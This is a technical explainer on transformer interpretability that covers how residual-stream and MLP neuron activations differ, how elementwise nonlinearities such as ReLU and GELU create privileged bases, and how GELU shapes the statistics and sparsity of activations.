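# Why MLP neuron activations differ from the residual stream: activation functions, privileged bases and where to fit sparse dictionaries

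## The parts of an MLP layer and the tools used to describe its activations

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token, which its layers update step by step. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who use a trained network's internal numbers to work out what it computes, pay particular attention to two kinds of vector. The residual stream is a running sum to which every layer adds its output. The neuron activations are inside the network's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and have just passed through a nonlinear function. Both belong to the same token at almost the same point in the computation, but they differ in the signs and sizes of their values, in how often extreme values occur, and in whether a single coordinate is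 worth looking at on its own. These differences matter because researchers who fit large sparse "dictionaries" to such vectors have to decide which vector to fit.

### One token through one block

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. GPT-2 small, a 12-block model that OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards, but researchers still often study it. As an example, we can give the model the text "The cat sat down" and follow the token "cat" into one of the middle blocks.

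The token "cat" arrives at the block as a vector of 768 numbers, its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream, computes something from it, and adds a linear projection of the result back in. The stream itself does no processing. In our block, the attention layer first adds information from earlier tokens (here, "The"). The MLP layer then works on the vector for "cat" alone.

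*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traces one behaviour of GPT-2 small, describes the MLP's input as the residual stream after layer normalisation. This operation subtracts the mean of a token's 768 residual stream values from each of them and divides the results by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) fold the gains and offsets into the next layer of weights, which does not change what the model computes. The division cannot be folded into fixed weights because the divisor is different for each token.

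Call the normalised vector x. The MLP layer then computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where W_in and W_out are learned matrices, b_in and b_out are learned biases, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Reading from the inside out:

1. W_in has 3,072 rows, one per neuron. Multiplying by x and adding b_in gives 3,072 pre-activations. Each is a weighted sum of the 768 inputs plus a constant, so up to here everything is linear in x.
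2. σ turns each pre-activation into a neuron activation.
3. W_out, the down-projection, turns the 3,072 neuron activations back into 768 numbers. With b_out added, these are the MLP output, which goes into the residual stream.

The last step can also be described as adding up the columns of W_out. Each neuron has one column, a fixed vector of 768 numbers, which is multiplied by the neuron's activation and added to the MLP output. A neuron with activation 0 therefore adds nothing to the output.

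Everything interesting here depends on σ. Without it the two matrices would multiply out to a single 768-by-768 matrix and the 3,072 neurons would be a roundabout way of writing down a linear map. Two choices of σ will come up repeatedly:

- ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).
- GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard Gaussian is at most z.

GPT-2 uses the GELU activation function, which Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016). GELU weights an input by its value, whereas ReLU keeps or zeroes it depending on its sign.

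A researcher can record the token's vector at any of five sites, and papers do not agree on what to call them.

| Site | Formula | Numbers per token, GPT-2 small | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | r | 768 | hidden state |
| Normalised input | x = LayerNorm(r) | 768 | normalised hidden state |
| Pre-activation | W_in x + b_in | 3,072 | pre-GELU value |
| Neuron activation | σ(W_in x + b_in) | 3,072 | MLP activation, post-GELU value |
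| MLP output | W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out | 768 | MLP increment |

"Neuron" is the least consistently used of these terms. *Emergent Specialization* (2025), a study of neurons that respond to rare tokens, uses it in the standard sense, for the entries of the vector just after σ. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier work comparing learned dictionaries with the model's own units used the coordinates of the MLP output as the baseline. Those coordinates come after the down-projection, so they are not neurons in the standard sense.

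### Features, superposition, interference and privileged bases

Researchers hope to find features in these vectors. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as that the text is about medicine or that the previous token was a comma. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In the classic example, from word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", as if "gender" were a direction that one could add or subtract. If several features are active at once, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how active its feature is. Most of this vocabulary comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues say they aren't confident in any definition of "feature" and offer three working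 ones.

If every feature must have a direction at right angles to all the others, a residual stream of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 features. That looks like too few, because GPT-2 small has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons, all of which communicate through those 768 dimensions. The problem is worse in deeper models. By the 2021 paper's count, a 50-layer transformer of the usual proportions has 100 times as many neurons before its midpoint as the stream has dimensions, and the same number after it.

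According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles to each other. In the best-known toy example, a small network has to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature is rarely active, the network learns to point the five directions at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

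This arrangement makes the features interfere with one another. We read a feature off the vector by taking the vector's dot product with that feature's direction. Suppose the five directions have length one and only feature 1 is active, with value 1. The readout for feature 1 is correctly 1. The readouts for features 2 and 5, its neighbours in the pentagon, are cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and those for features 3 and 4 are cos 144° ≈ −0.81, though all four should be zero. Such errors do little harm if features are seldom active, since most of the time few or no other features are active to cause them.

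A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions. The 3,072 neuron axes are the standard example, because σ acts on each one separately. The axes of a word embedding, by contrast, are arbitrary. If you multiply the embedding by any invertible matrix and the next weights by the inverse, the model behaves exactly the same but every coordinate has a different meaning, so there is no reason to inspect any particular one. A privileged basis makes it sensible to look at single coordinates, but it does not guarantee that features line up with them, and Elhage and colleagues found that often they do not. The residual stream is also less free of special axes than the architecture suggests, since in many trained models a few of its coordinates take far larger values than the rest.

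Researchers often use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders to recover features from superposition. An SAE is a wide network trained to reconstruct an activation vector from a small number of active units, in the hope that each unit will match one feature. A transcoder is also wide and sparse, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

### Mean, skewness and excess kurtosis

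This report mostly uses three numbers to describe how activations are distributed. X denotes the values, μ their mean and s their standard deviation.

- The mean μ is the ordinary average.
- Skewness is the average of ((X − μ)/s)³. It is 0 for a symmetric distribution and positive if the extreme values lie mostly on the high side.
- Excess kurtosis is the average of ((X − μ)/s)⁴, minus 3. It measures how heavy the tails are, and the 3 is there so that a Gaussian scores 0.

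For example, if a fraction p of the values equals 1 and the rest equal 0, the excess kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6. This is −2, the lowest possible value, when half the values are 1, about 5 when one in ten is 1, and about 95 when one in a hundred is 1. A large excess kurtosis therefore suggests that rare entries account for most of the variance, which is roughly what one would expect from a layer where few neurons are active at a time.

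*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) subtracts 3 when computing kurtosis, so a Gaussian neuron has kurtosis 0. Gurnee and colleagues do not subtract 3, so a Gaussian neuron has kurtosis 3 in their paper. From here on, this report uses the first convention, called excess kurtosis, and subtracts 3 from values published on the other scale.

It also helps to check which distribution a reported kurtosis describes. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* computes it across the vocabulary, using a neuron's weights rather than its activations, to find out whether the neuron strongly promotes or suppresses a small set of tokens.

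### Per-token and per-neuron statistics

Even for activations, skewness and kurtosis can be computed over two different sets of values. A small table of invented activations for four tokens and four neurons shows how much the results can differ.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Per-token mean | Per-token skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 1.12 |
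| "cat" | 1 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 1.02 |
| "sat" | 1 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 3.5 | 1.07 |
| "down" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 3.5 | 1.12 |
| Per-neuron mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | | |
| Per-neuron skewness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |

(The table uses skewness because four numbers are too few for heavy tails: their excess kurtosis cannot rise above −0.67.)

A per-token statistic summarises a row, which holds the coordinates of one activation vector. A per-neuron statistic summarises a column, which holds one coordinate's values over many tokens. Every row here is strongly skewed because neuron 4's value is much larger than the others, but every column is perfectly symmetric. Neuron 4 is large on every token, and its variation between tokens is not unusual. None of these neurons responds selectively to rare inputs, although someone who saw only the rows might conclude that they do.

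If the labels are swapped, so that the rows are neurons and the columns are tokens, three tokens leave all four neurons near 1 and one token drives them all to about 10. Every neuron is now skewed across tokens, while every token's vector is symmetric. This pattern is less contrived than it looks, as Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. The two statistics agree when each neuron is active only on its own few tokens, which is perhaps why they are so easy to confuse. Averaging the per-token skewnesses does not give the per-neuron skewness. With the original labels their mean is 1.08, but that number still describes how activations are distributed across neurons within each token.

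Before the learned gains are applied, layer normalisation preserves the per-token skewness and kurtosis of the residual stream, because it subtracts one constant from every entry of a token's vector and divides every entry by another. It can change the per-coordinate skewness and kurtosis, because the divisor differs between tokens.

To test whether the residual stream's axes are special, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the kurtosis over the coordinates of each token's vector and averaged it over many tokens. They reasoned that a random direction in a high-dimensional space has coordinates that look like draws from a Gaussian. If features point in random directions, a sum of features also looks Gaussian, and the vector's excess kurtosis should be about 0. A clearly positive value means that the axes are not arbitrary, but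 a value of 0 is less conclusive because it could also arise if the features' own activations were Gaussian. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) also computes kurtosis over the coordinates at each layer and position, to measure outliers.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for "universal" neurons, which respond to the same inputs in models trained from different random starting points. To test whether these neurons are selective, they computed the skewness and kurtosis of each neuron's pre-activation over 100 million tokens. The universal neurons, about 1 to 5 percent of all neurons, have high values of both, which fits a neuron that is usually off and occasionally strongly on. The others typically have skewness and excess kurtosis near 0, like a Gaussian.

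In *Sliding Networks*, Zhou and Bordelon (2026) recorded pre-activations in a GPT-2-style model with the same widths of 768 and 3,072, and found a median excess kurtosis of 54.8 in the first block. This figure would not be comparable with the earlier value near 0 even if the models were matched, because Zhou and Bordelon standardise each token's vector separately and compute kurtosis over its 3,072 coordinates. Such a vector contains one draw from each of 3,072 different distributions. If a few neurons have means far from the rest, or vary much more widely, the vector will have heavy tails even when every neuron is Gaussian over tokens, as with neuron 4 in the table. Differences in the models' training may well explain some of the gap. The first block is also an extreme case, since the median over all twelve blocks is only 0.51.

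## How an elementwise nonlinearity makes the neuron axes special

The nonlinearity σ acts on each neuron axis separately. We can test the effect of this by rotating the vectors at some site in the model and checking whether new weights could make the model compute the same function as before. If they could, the axes at that site are as arbitrary as those of a word embedding. New weights can compensate for a rotation of the residual stream, but not for a rotation of the pre-activations.

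### Rotating the residual stream

Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR is the identity and Rr has the same length as r. We want every residual stream vector r to become Rr, which takes two changes to the weights:

1. Multiply every matrix and bias that writes to the stream by R on the left. The embedding and all the layers now write rotated vectors, and a sum of rotated vectors is the rotated sum.
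2. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Rᵀ on the right. W_in, for example, becomes W_in Rᵀ, and W_in Rᵀ(Rr) = W_in r.

The rotation changes all 768 coordinates of the stream but leaves every pre-activation and the model's final output the same. The MLP output is added to the stream, so it rotates too. This is why Arora and colleagues do not count the MLP output's coordinates as a privileged basis.

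Layer normalisation depends on the axes, because it subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) moves these two steps, which are both linear, into the neighbouring weight matrices. What remains is RMSNorm, which only divides the vector by its root mean square. Rotation preserves lengths, so rotating the vector before or after RMSNorm gives the same result. This does not hold for a general invertible matrix, which can change lengths.

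In 2023, Elhage and colleagues tried this on a real transformer. They trained it with a normalisation that does not subtract the mean and has a single learned scale, then multiplied a random rotation into all the matrices that read or write the residual stream. On average, the loss rose by a tiny fraction of its baseline of about 3.02 nats, and changing the random seed made a much larger difference.

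### Rotating the pre-activations

We can try the same thing one step later, on the vector of pre-activations z. Replacing W_in with RW_in and b_in with Rb_in turns z into Rz. Without σ, replacing W_out with W_out Rᵀ would undo the rotation. With σ in between, it does so only if σ(Rz) = Rσ(z).

A two-dimensional example shows that this fails for ReLU. Take z = (1, −1) and rotate it anticlockwise by 45 degrees, which sends (a, b) to 0.71 × (a − b, a + b).

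- Rotate, then apply ReLU: (1, −1) becomes (1.41, 0), and ReLU leaves it there.
- Apply ReLU, then rotate: (1, −1) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71).

The two results differ even in length, and no matrix other than Rᵀ can repair the damage after the ReLU either. ReLU sends both (0, −1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0). If we apply R first, they end up at (0.71, 0) and (0, 0). The original layer maps these two inputs to the same point and the rotated layer doesn't, so no later operation can turn the original layer's activations into the rotated layer's.

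### Which transformations pass through each nonlinearity

Some changes of coordinates do pass through. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, say that an invertible matrix A passes through σ if there is another invertible matrix B such that σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. We can then replace W_in by AW_in, b_in by Ab_in and W_out by W_out B⁻¹, and the layer computes the same function. Which matrices qualify depends on σ:

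| σ | Matrices that pass through |
|---|---|
| Identity (no nonlinearity) | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Permutations of the neurons, combined with rescaling each neuron by a positive number |
| tanh | Permutations, combined with sign flips |
| GELU, SiLU | Permutations only |

Most of these results come from Godfrey and colleagues. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) reports that tanh allows sign flips and that SiLU, a smooth function similar to GELU, allows no rescaling. In gated layers, one can also flip the signs of both a neuron's linear input and its output weights without changing the layer's output.

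Permutations always pass, because relabelling the neurons before or after an elementwise function comes to the same thing. The more surprising half of the result is that mixing neurons is never allowed, whatever the elementwise function, as long as it is nonlinear. Godfrey and colleagues prove this by differentiation. Suppose σ(Az) = Bσ(z), and differentiate the i-th coordinate with respect to z_j:

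σ′(Σ_k a_ik z_k) · a_ij = b_ij · σ′(z_j)

Suppose row i of A had two nonzero entries, a_ij and a_ik. If we hold z_j fixed at a value where σ′(z_j) is not zero and vary z_k, the right side stays constant while the left side changes, because σ is nonlinear and so its slope varies. This contradiction means each row of A has just one nonzero entry, so A is a permutation combined with a rescaling of each neuron.

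If σ is ReLU, multiplying its input by any positive λ multiplies its output by λ, because max(λz, 0) = λ max(z, 0). If σ is GELU, no λ other than 1 makes GELU(λz) a constant multiple of GELU(z). Suppose some λ did. Since GELU(z) = zΦ(z), the ratio Φ(λz)/Φ(z) would also be constant. λ would have to be positive, because a negative λ would make the numerator fall and the denominator rise as z increases. As z grows, both Φ(λz) and Φ(z) approach 1, so their ratio would be 1, and Φ(λz) = Φ(z) for all z only if λ = 1. For example, GELU(2) is about 1.95, but twice GELU(1) is about 1.68.

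GELU's failure to scale exactly with its input is moderate. For standard Gaussian inputs and a large factor λ, Godfrey and colleagues put the root-mean-square gap between GELU(λz) and λGELU(z) at about 0.127λ, roughly 18 percent of the output's root-mean-square size.

In a ReLU layer, but not a GELU layer, we can multiply one neuron's activations by 100 and divide its output weights by 100 without changing the layer's function. Of the statistics in the previous section, that neuron's per-neuron skewness and kurtosis stay the same, because neither depends on scale. The per-token kurtosis may change a lot, because one coordinate of every vector is now 100 times larger. So per-token kurtosis in a ReLU layer depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

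A nonlinearity makes the neuron axes special only when it acts on coordinates one at a time. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) uses a version of tanh, tanh(|z|) · z/|z|, that squashes a vector's length but keeps its direction. This function is nonlinear, but it singles out no axes because rotating the vector before or after applying it gives the same result.

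Experiments on trained networks agree with the algebra. Godfrey and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional image classifier, whose channels correspond to neurons, on the CIFAR-10 dataset. They transformed the pre-activations of one layer, froze the network up to that point and trained the rest for another 50 epochs. A random rotation reduced accuracy significantly more than a random permutation with positive rescaling. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated and froze one layer after another in a similar network, retraining the remaining layers each time. The error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random, untrained weights.

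For transformers the evidence is less direct. Theus and colleagues aligned independently trained GPT-2 models using one rotation for the whole residual stream, a permutation of the neurons in each MLP layer and a similar reshuffling of attention heads. They could then interpolate linearly between the models' weights with little or no rise in loss. Much of the difference between the models therefore seems to have been in their coordinates.

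### Why training may align features with neurons

Nothing so far requires the neurons to represent anything in particular. The usual argument that they will is based on thresholds. Suppose a ReLU layer has two neurons and receives two features, f₁ and f₂, which are usually 0, and that values below 0.5 are mostly interference, so the model does better if it discards them.

If each feature has its own neuron, a bias of −0.5 on each neuron is enough. Neuron 1 computes ReLU(f₁ − 0.5) and neuron 2 computes ReLU(f₂ − 0.5), so each neuron's output depends only on its own feature.

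Now spread the features over both neurons with the 45-degree rotation from before, so that the pre-activations, before the bias, are 0.71(f₁ − f₂) and 0.71(f₁ + f₂). Compare two inputs:

- f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 0.8 give (−0.57, 0.57). The layer should keep f₂.
- f₁ = 0.4 and f₂ = 0.4 give (0, 0.57). The layer should discard both.

After a bias of −0.5 and the ReLU, both inputs become (0, 0.07), so downstream computation can't distinguish them. Each neuron thresholds a mixture of the features, so whether one feature gets through depends on the other's value. Gradient descent may therefore favor the aligned arrangement, at least for features that benefit from separate thresholds.

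*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) shows this effect in small networks. When the hidden layer is linear, one can rotate the hidden vectors freely, and the individual weights are hard to interpret. Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer made many neurons represent a single feature each. This model is weak evidence, because its task was only to reproduce its input, and the hidden ReLU made that harder. If the hidden layer had a bias, training made it positive and pushed the neurons into the range where ReLU is linear. The paper therefore also tests a network trained to compute absolute values, a task that requires the ReLUs. The network can do this with two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When features were active often enough, each neuron again represented just one.

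Bird tested the cause more directly by moving the special axes. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), he trained small image autoencoders in which tanh acts along a chosen set of directions instead of the neuron axes, for example 48 directions in a layer of 24 neurons. Before training, the activation vectors clustered around neither the chosen directions nor the neuron axes. After training, they clustered around the chosen directions and showed no alignment with the neuron axes. He also avoided optimisers and initialisations that might favour particular axes, and put no activation function before the layer he measured, so the clustering had to come from what the encoder had learned. Because the networks are very small and their activation function is unusual, I would treat the results as good evidence that the mechanism exists but poor evidence of how strong it is in a language model.

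### Where the argument stops

A privileged basis makes it useful for features to align with neurons, but other pressures can outweigh this, mainly a shortage of neurons. In the absolute-value experiments, Elhage and colleagues gave a network 100 features and 40 neurons. As they made the features rarer, neurons that had each represented one feature began to represent several. Many ended up with one heavily weighted primary feature and some secondary ones with smaller weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron nearly all come from its primary feature, while its weaker activations come from a mixture, so a researcher who looked only at the top examples would think the neuron represented a single feature.

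The symmetry argument also doesn't determine which feature each neuron represents, or whether two training runs will assign features to neurons in the same way. Brown and colleagues compared pairs of image networks trained from different random starting points, matching their neurons as closely as possible. Making the networks up to 32 times wider barely improved the average correlation between matched neurons. But *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that such pairs match better along their neuron axes than after a rotation, so the agreement is above chance. The two findings are compatible if networks share only some neurons, which is consistent with the small fraction of universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found.

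### Three separate claims about an axis

People who call the neuron axes special may mean that the architecture treats them differently from other directions, that activations have different statistics along them, or that single neurons are interpretable. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

We can determine from the formula for σ, without running the model, whether the architecture treats an axis differently. The answer is the same for random weights as for trained ones.

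Whether activation statistics differ between the neuron axes and other directions has to be measured. Just after a ReLU they differ almost automatically, because no neuron's activation is ever negative, while the difference between two neurons' activations can have either sign. Before the nonlinearity, the architecture doesn't guarantee such a difference, as Bird's untrained autoencoders show. The statistics can also differ along axes that the architecture doesn't single out. The transformer that Elhage and colleagues rotated with almost no effect on its loss still had heavy-tailed activations along its original residual stream axes. Something in training must have singled out those axes, and Elhage and colleagues suspect the Adam optimiser.

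A neuron can have unusual statistics without being interpretable. For example, a neuron might have value 1 when any of three unrelated features is present and 0 otherwise. If each feature is present on 1 percent of tokens and no two occur together, the neuron is on for 3 percent of tokens and its excess kurtosis is about 28. Its activations are far from Gaussian, but it has no single meaning.

Godfrey and colleagues tested whether neurons are more interpretable than other directions in three image classifiers. They gradually rotated the axes and counted how many units matched a concept from a fixed list. In a standard ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to the output of each residual block, the count fell as they rotated away from the neuron axes. When they removed that ReLU and retrained the network, rotation no longer reduced the count. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation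 function there, rotation increased it. The two networks without the ReLU had far fewer matching units than the standard ResNet-50 on any axes. These results support the idea that an elementwise nonlinearity makes neurons more interpretable than other directions, though only for image models and the concepts on the list.

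## What GELU does to the sign, size and tails of its input

A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, which is enough to make its axis look different from other directions. GPT-2 uses GELU, which allows negative activations, but only small ones. Its effect on a signal depends on the mean and spread of the pre-activations. If the pre-activations are Gaussian, we can calculate nearly all of that effect.

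### The function and two identities

Hendrycks and Gimpel derived GELU(x) = xΦ(x) from random masking. The mask multiplies each input x by 1 with probability Φ(x), the chance that a standard Gaussian draw is at most x, and by 0 otherwise, so the average result is xΦ(x). They chose the Gaussian because neuron inputs tend to follow a normal distribution, especially with batch normalisation. An input of 2 is larger than about 98 percent of draws, so GELU keeps about 98 percent of it, but only about 2 percent of an input of −2.

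| x | GELU(x) | ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.004 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.046 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.159 | 0 |
| −0.75 | −0.170 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.580 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.954 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.996 | 3 |

Since Φ(x) is always positive, GELU never changes the sign of its input. Its slope is Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The slope is zero at about x = −0.75, where GELU reaches its minimum of −0.17. As x decreases further, the output rises back towards 0, so an activation of −0.1 could come from a pre-activation of −0.25 or of −1.50. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives the second derivative as φ(x)(2 − x²), which is zero at ±√2. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the function as curved at all points, which is true except at those two.

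Two identities make GELU much easier to think about. The first uses the fact that Φ(x) + Φ(−x) = 1:

GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = xΦ(x) + xΦ(−x) = x

Half of this difference is the odd part of the function, so GELU(x) is x/2 plus the even function x(Φ(x) − ½), which has the same value at x and −x. ReLU splits in the same way, into x/2 + |x|/2. The two functions share the linear part x/2, and GELU only rounds off the corner of |x|/2 at zero.

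Two neurons with opposite input weights can separate GELU's even and odd parts. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds their outputs to get twice the even part, which approaches |x| for large inputs. Subtracting one output from the other gives x exactly, so the pair can pass a signal through the layer unchanged.

For the second identity, we subtract ReLU from GELU. If x is positive, the difference is xΦ(x) − x = −xΦ(−x). If x is negative, ReLU is 0 and the difference is xΦ(x). Both cases fit one formula:

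GELU(x) − ReLU(x) = −|x|Φ(−|x|)

The right side is GELU evaluated at −|x|, so it is never below −0.17. GELU lies below ReLU everywhere except at 0, by the same amount at x as at −x, and the two never differ by more than 0.17. The gap also closes quickly. *Complexity Measures* shows that for positive x it is at most φ(x), which is 0.0044 at x = 3. (The actual gap there is 0.0040.)

### A Gaussian pre-activation with mean 0

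The results below assume that a neuron's pre-activation is a standard Gaussian over tokens, so they are per-neuron statistics. They would also describe a single token's vector if all the neurons in the layer had this distribution and were independent.

Stein's identity gives the mean of GELU's output. If x is a standard Gaussian, the average of x·f(x) equals the average of f′(x). GELU is x·Φ(x), so setting f = Φ shows that its mean is the average of φ(x), which is 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282.

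Setting f(x) = xΦ(x)² gives the second moment, the average of the squared output, as the average of Φ(x)² plus the average of 2xΦ(x)φ(x). If x is a standard Gaussian, Φ(x) is uniform between 0 and 1, so the first average is 1/3. The second is 1/(2π√3) ≈ 0.092, and the total is 0.425. *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (2026) obtains the same two terms by integrating by parts.

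ReLU is simpler because it keeps the positive half of the Gaussian and sets the rest to zero. The output's second moment is 1/2, half that of the input, and its mean is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) studies why transformer activations are hard to store in few bits. It computes the first four moments for both functions and gives an excess kurtosis of 3.08 for GELU and 2.41 for ReLU. The moments also imply the skewness values in the table below, whose last two columns are for a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 1.

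| | GELU, mean 0 | ReLU, mean 0 | GELU, mean −1 | ReLU, mean −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean output | 0.282 | 0.399 | −0.020 | 0.083 |
| Second moment | 0.425 | 0.500 | 0.067 | 0.075 |
| Skewness | 1.77 | 1.64 | 4.10 | 4.12 |
| Excess kurtosis | 3.08 | 2.41 | 21.6 | 19.9 |
| Outputs below zero | 50% | 0% | 84% | 0% |
| Share of second moment from outputs below zero | 1.9% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

The input had skewness 0 and excess kurtosis 0, so the nonlinearity produced all of the asymmetry and the heavy tail. GELU's output has a heavier tail than ReLU's, even though GELU is the smoother function, because its mean is lower by 0.117. Large outputs are almost identical under both functions, and so are the standard deviations (0.588 for GELU and 0.584 for ReLU), so the same large output lies further from GELU's mean. An input of 3 ends up 4.6 standard deviations above the mean after GELU and 4.5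 after ReLU, and kurtosis magnifies this difference because it uses the fourth power of each distance from the mean.

On standard Gaussian input, half of GELU's outputs are negative, but they contribute only about 1.9 percent of its second moment. The root-mean-square gap between GELU and ReLU is 0.127, the same number that appears in Godfrey and colleagues' estimate of how far GELU departs from exact scaling. The mean-square gap is about 0.016. Because the gap is the same at x and −x, negative inputs account for half of this, or 0.008. ReLU is zero on those inputs, so the gap is GELU's own output, and 0.008 is what the negative outputs contribute to the second moment of 0.425.

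### A neuron that is usually off

A neuron that responds to something rare is usually off, so a mean of 0 describes it poorly. We can model it crudely by moving the Gaussian's mean to −1 and keeping its standard deviation at 1, which makes the pre-activation positive on only 16 percent of tokens.

For a Gaussian input with mean μ and standard deviation s, the mean output of GELU is

μΦ(μ/√(1 + s²)) + (s²/√(1 + s²)) φ(μ/√(1 + s²))

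*An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) derives this formula, and *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) extends it to an exact expression for the covariance between two GELU neurons. With μ = −1 and s = 1, the two terms are −0.240 and 0.220, so the mean is −0.020. The many small negative outputs slightly outweigh the few large positive ones. ReLU has no negative outputs, and its mean for the same μ and s is 0.083. With s = 1, GELU's mean output changes sign when μ is about −0.87.

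Excess kurtosis has risen from 3.08 to 21.6, although the input is still exactly Gaussian and only its mean has changed. A heavy-tailed activation is therefore not evidence of a heavy-tailed pre-activation, since the neuron may just have a negative bias. It is safer to infer the activation's shape from the pre-activation's, because GELU turns a nearly Gaussian pre-activation of ordinary size into a skewed, heavy-tailed activation. Gurnee and colleagues found pre-activations of this kind for most neurons in their models.

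The negative outputs are now 84 percent of all outputs and account for 17 percent of the total squared size, about nine times their share of it when the mean was 0. No single negative output has become larger, but the positive outputs have become rarer and mostly smaller.

### A mean vector, and two unequal sides

A neuron's mean activation is usually not zero, so a layer of neurons has a nonzero mean vector, which raises the cosine similarity between unrelated tokens. If GPT-2 small's 3,072 neurons had independent standard Gaussian pre-activations, the activation vectors of two unrelated tokens would have a dot product of about 3,072 × 0.282² and squared lengths of about 3,072 × 0.425. Their cosine similarity would therefore be about 0.19, compared with 0.32 for ReLU and close to 0 before the nonlinearity. To test whether two tokens activate similar neurons, it is better to subtract the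 mean vector first.

At a mean of −1, the figure falls to about 0.09 for ReLU and to less than 0.01 for GELU, because GELU's positive and negative outputs almost cancel. A real layer contains neurons with many different means, so its mean vector will be uneven.

The positive side has no upper limit, whereas the negative side stops at −0.17. A GELU neuron can therefore add a large multiple of its column of W_out to the residual stream but can subtract at most 0.17 times that column. A pre-activation of 5 gives nearly 30 times the largest possible negative activation. In practice a GELU neuron thus has one direction in which it writes strongly, and a faint echo in the opposite direction. (Gated neurons, which multiply two inputs together, can write strongly in both.)

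### What "sparse" means when nothing is exactly zero

We can measure sparsity in a ReLU layer by counting the activations that are exactly zero. This doesn't work for GELU, because xΦ(x) is zero only when x is zero, and a continuous pre-activation almost never is. Rounding does produce some exact zeros. In 32-bit precision, the tanh-based approximation to GELU that Hendrycks and Gimpel used rounds to zero for inputs below about −5, where the true values are only around a millionth in magnitude.

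How sparse a GELU layer is depends heavily on the threshold below which we count an activation as inactive. The next table gives the percentage of activations whose absolute value exceeds each threshold, for the same Gaussian pre-activations as before.

| Threshold | GELU, mean 0 | ReLU, mean 0 | GELU, mean −1 | ReLU, mean −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 50% | 94% | 16% |
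| 0.1 | 77% | 46% | 59% | 14% |
| 0.17 | 39% | 43% | 10% | 12% |

The ReLU columns barely change with the threshold. In the GELU column for a mean of −1, the same neuron is active on 94 percent of tokens at a threshold of 0.01 and on 10 percent at 0.17. The percentage of a GELU model's neurons that are active on a typical token therefore means little without the threshold.

If one has to choose an absolute threshold, 0.17 is a reasonable choice, because any activation above it in absolute value must be positive. But activations below the threshold are not always negligible. When the input has a mean of 0, replacing them all with zero would remove 61 percent of the activations and only 2 percent of the total squared size. At a mean of −1, it would remove 90 percent and 17 percent. So this kind of pruning works better the less a neuron resembles an on-off switch, which is the opposite of what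 one would hope.

Using the same threshold for every neuron also fails to account for the output weights. An activation of 0.1 in a neuron whose column of W_out has length 20 changes the residual stream more than an activation of 1 in a neuron whose column has length 1. We can correct for this by multiplying each activation by the length of its neuron's column before applying the threshold, but we still won't know whether later layers use what the neuron wrote.

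Excess kurtosis can be computed without choosing a threshold, but it doesn't measure sparsity directly. GELU's outputs have higher excess kurtosis than ReLU's at both input means, 0 and −1, even though ReLU sets at least half of its outputs to exactly zero and GELU sets none.

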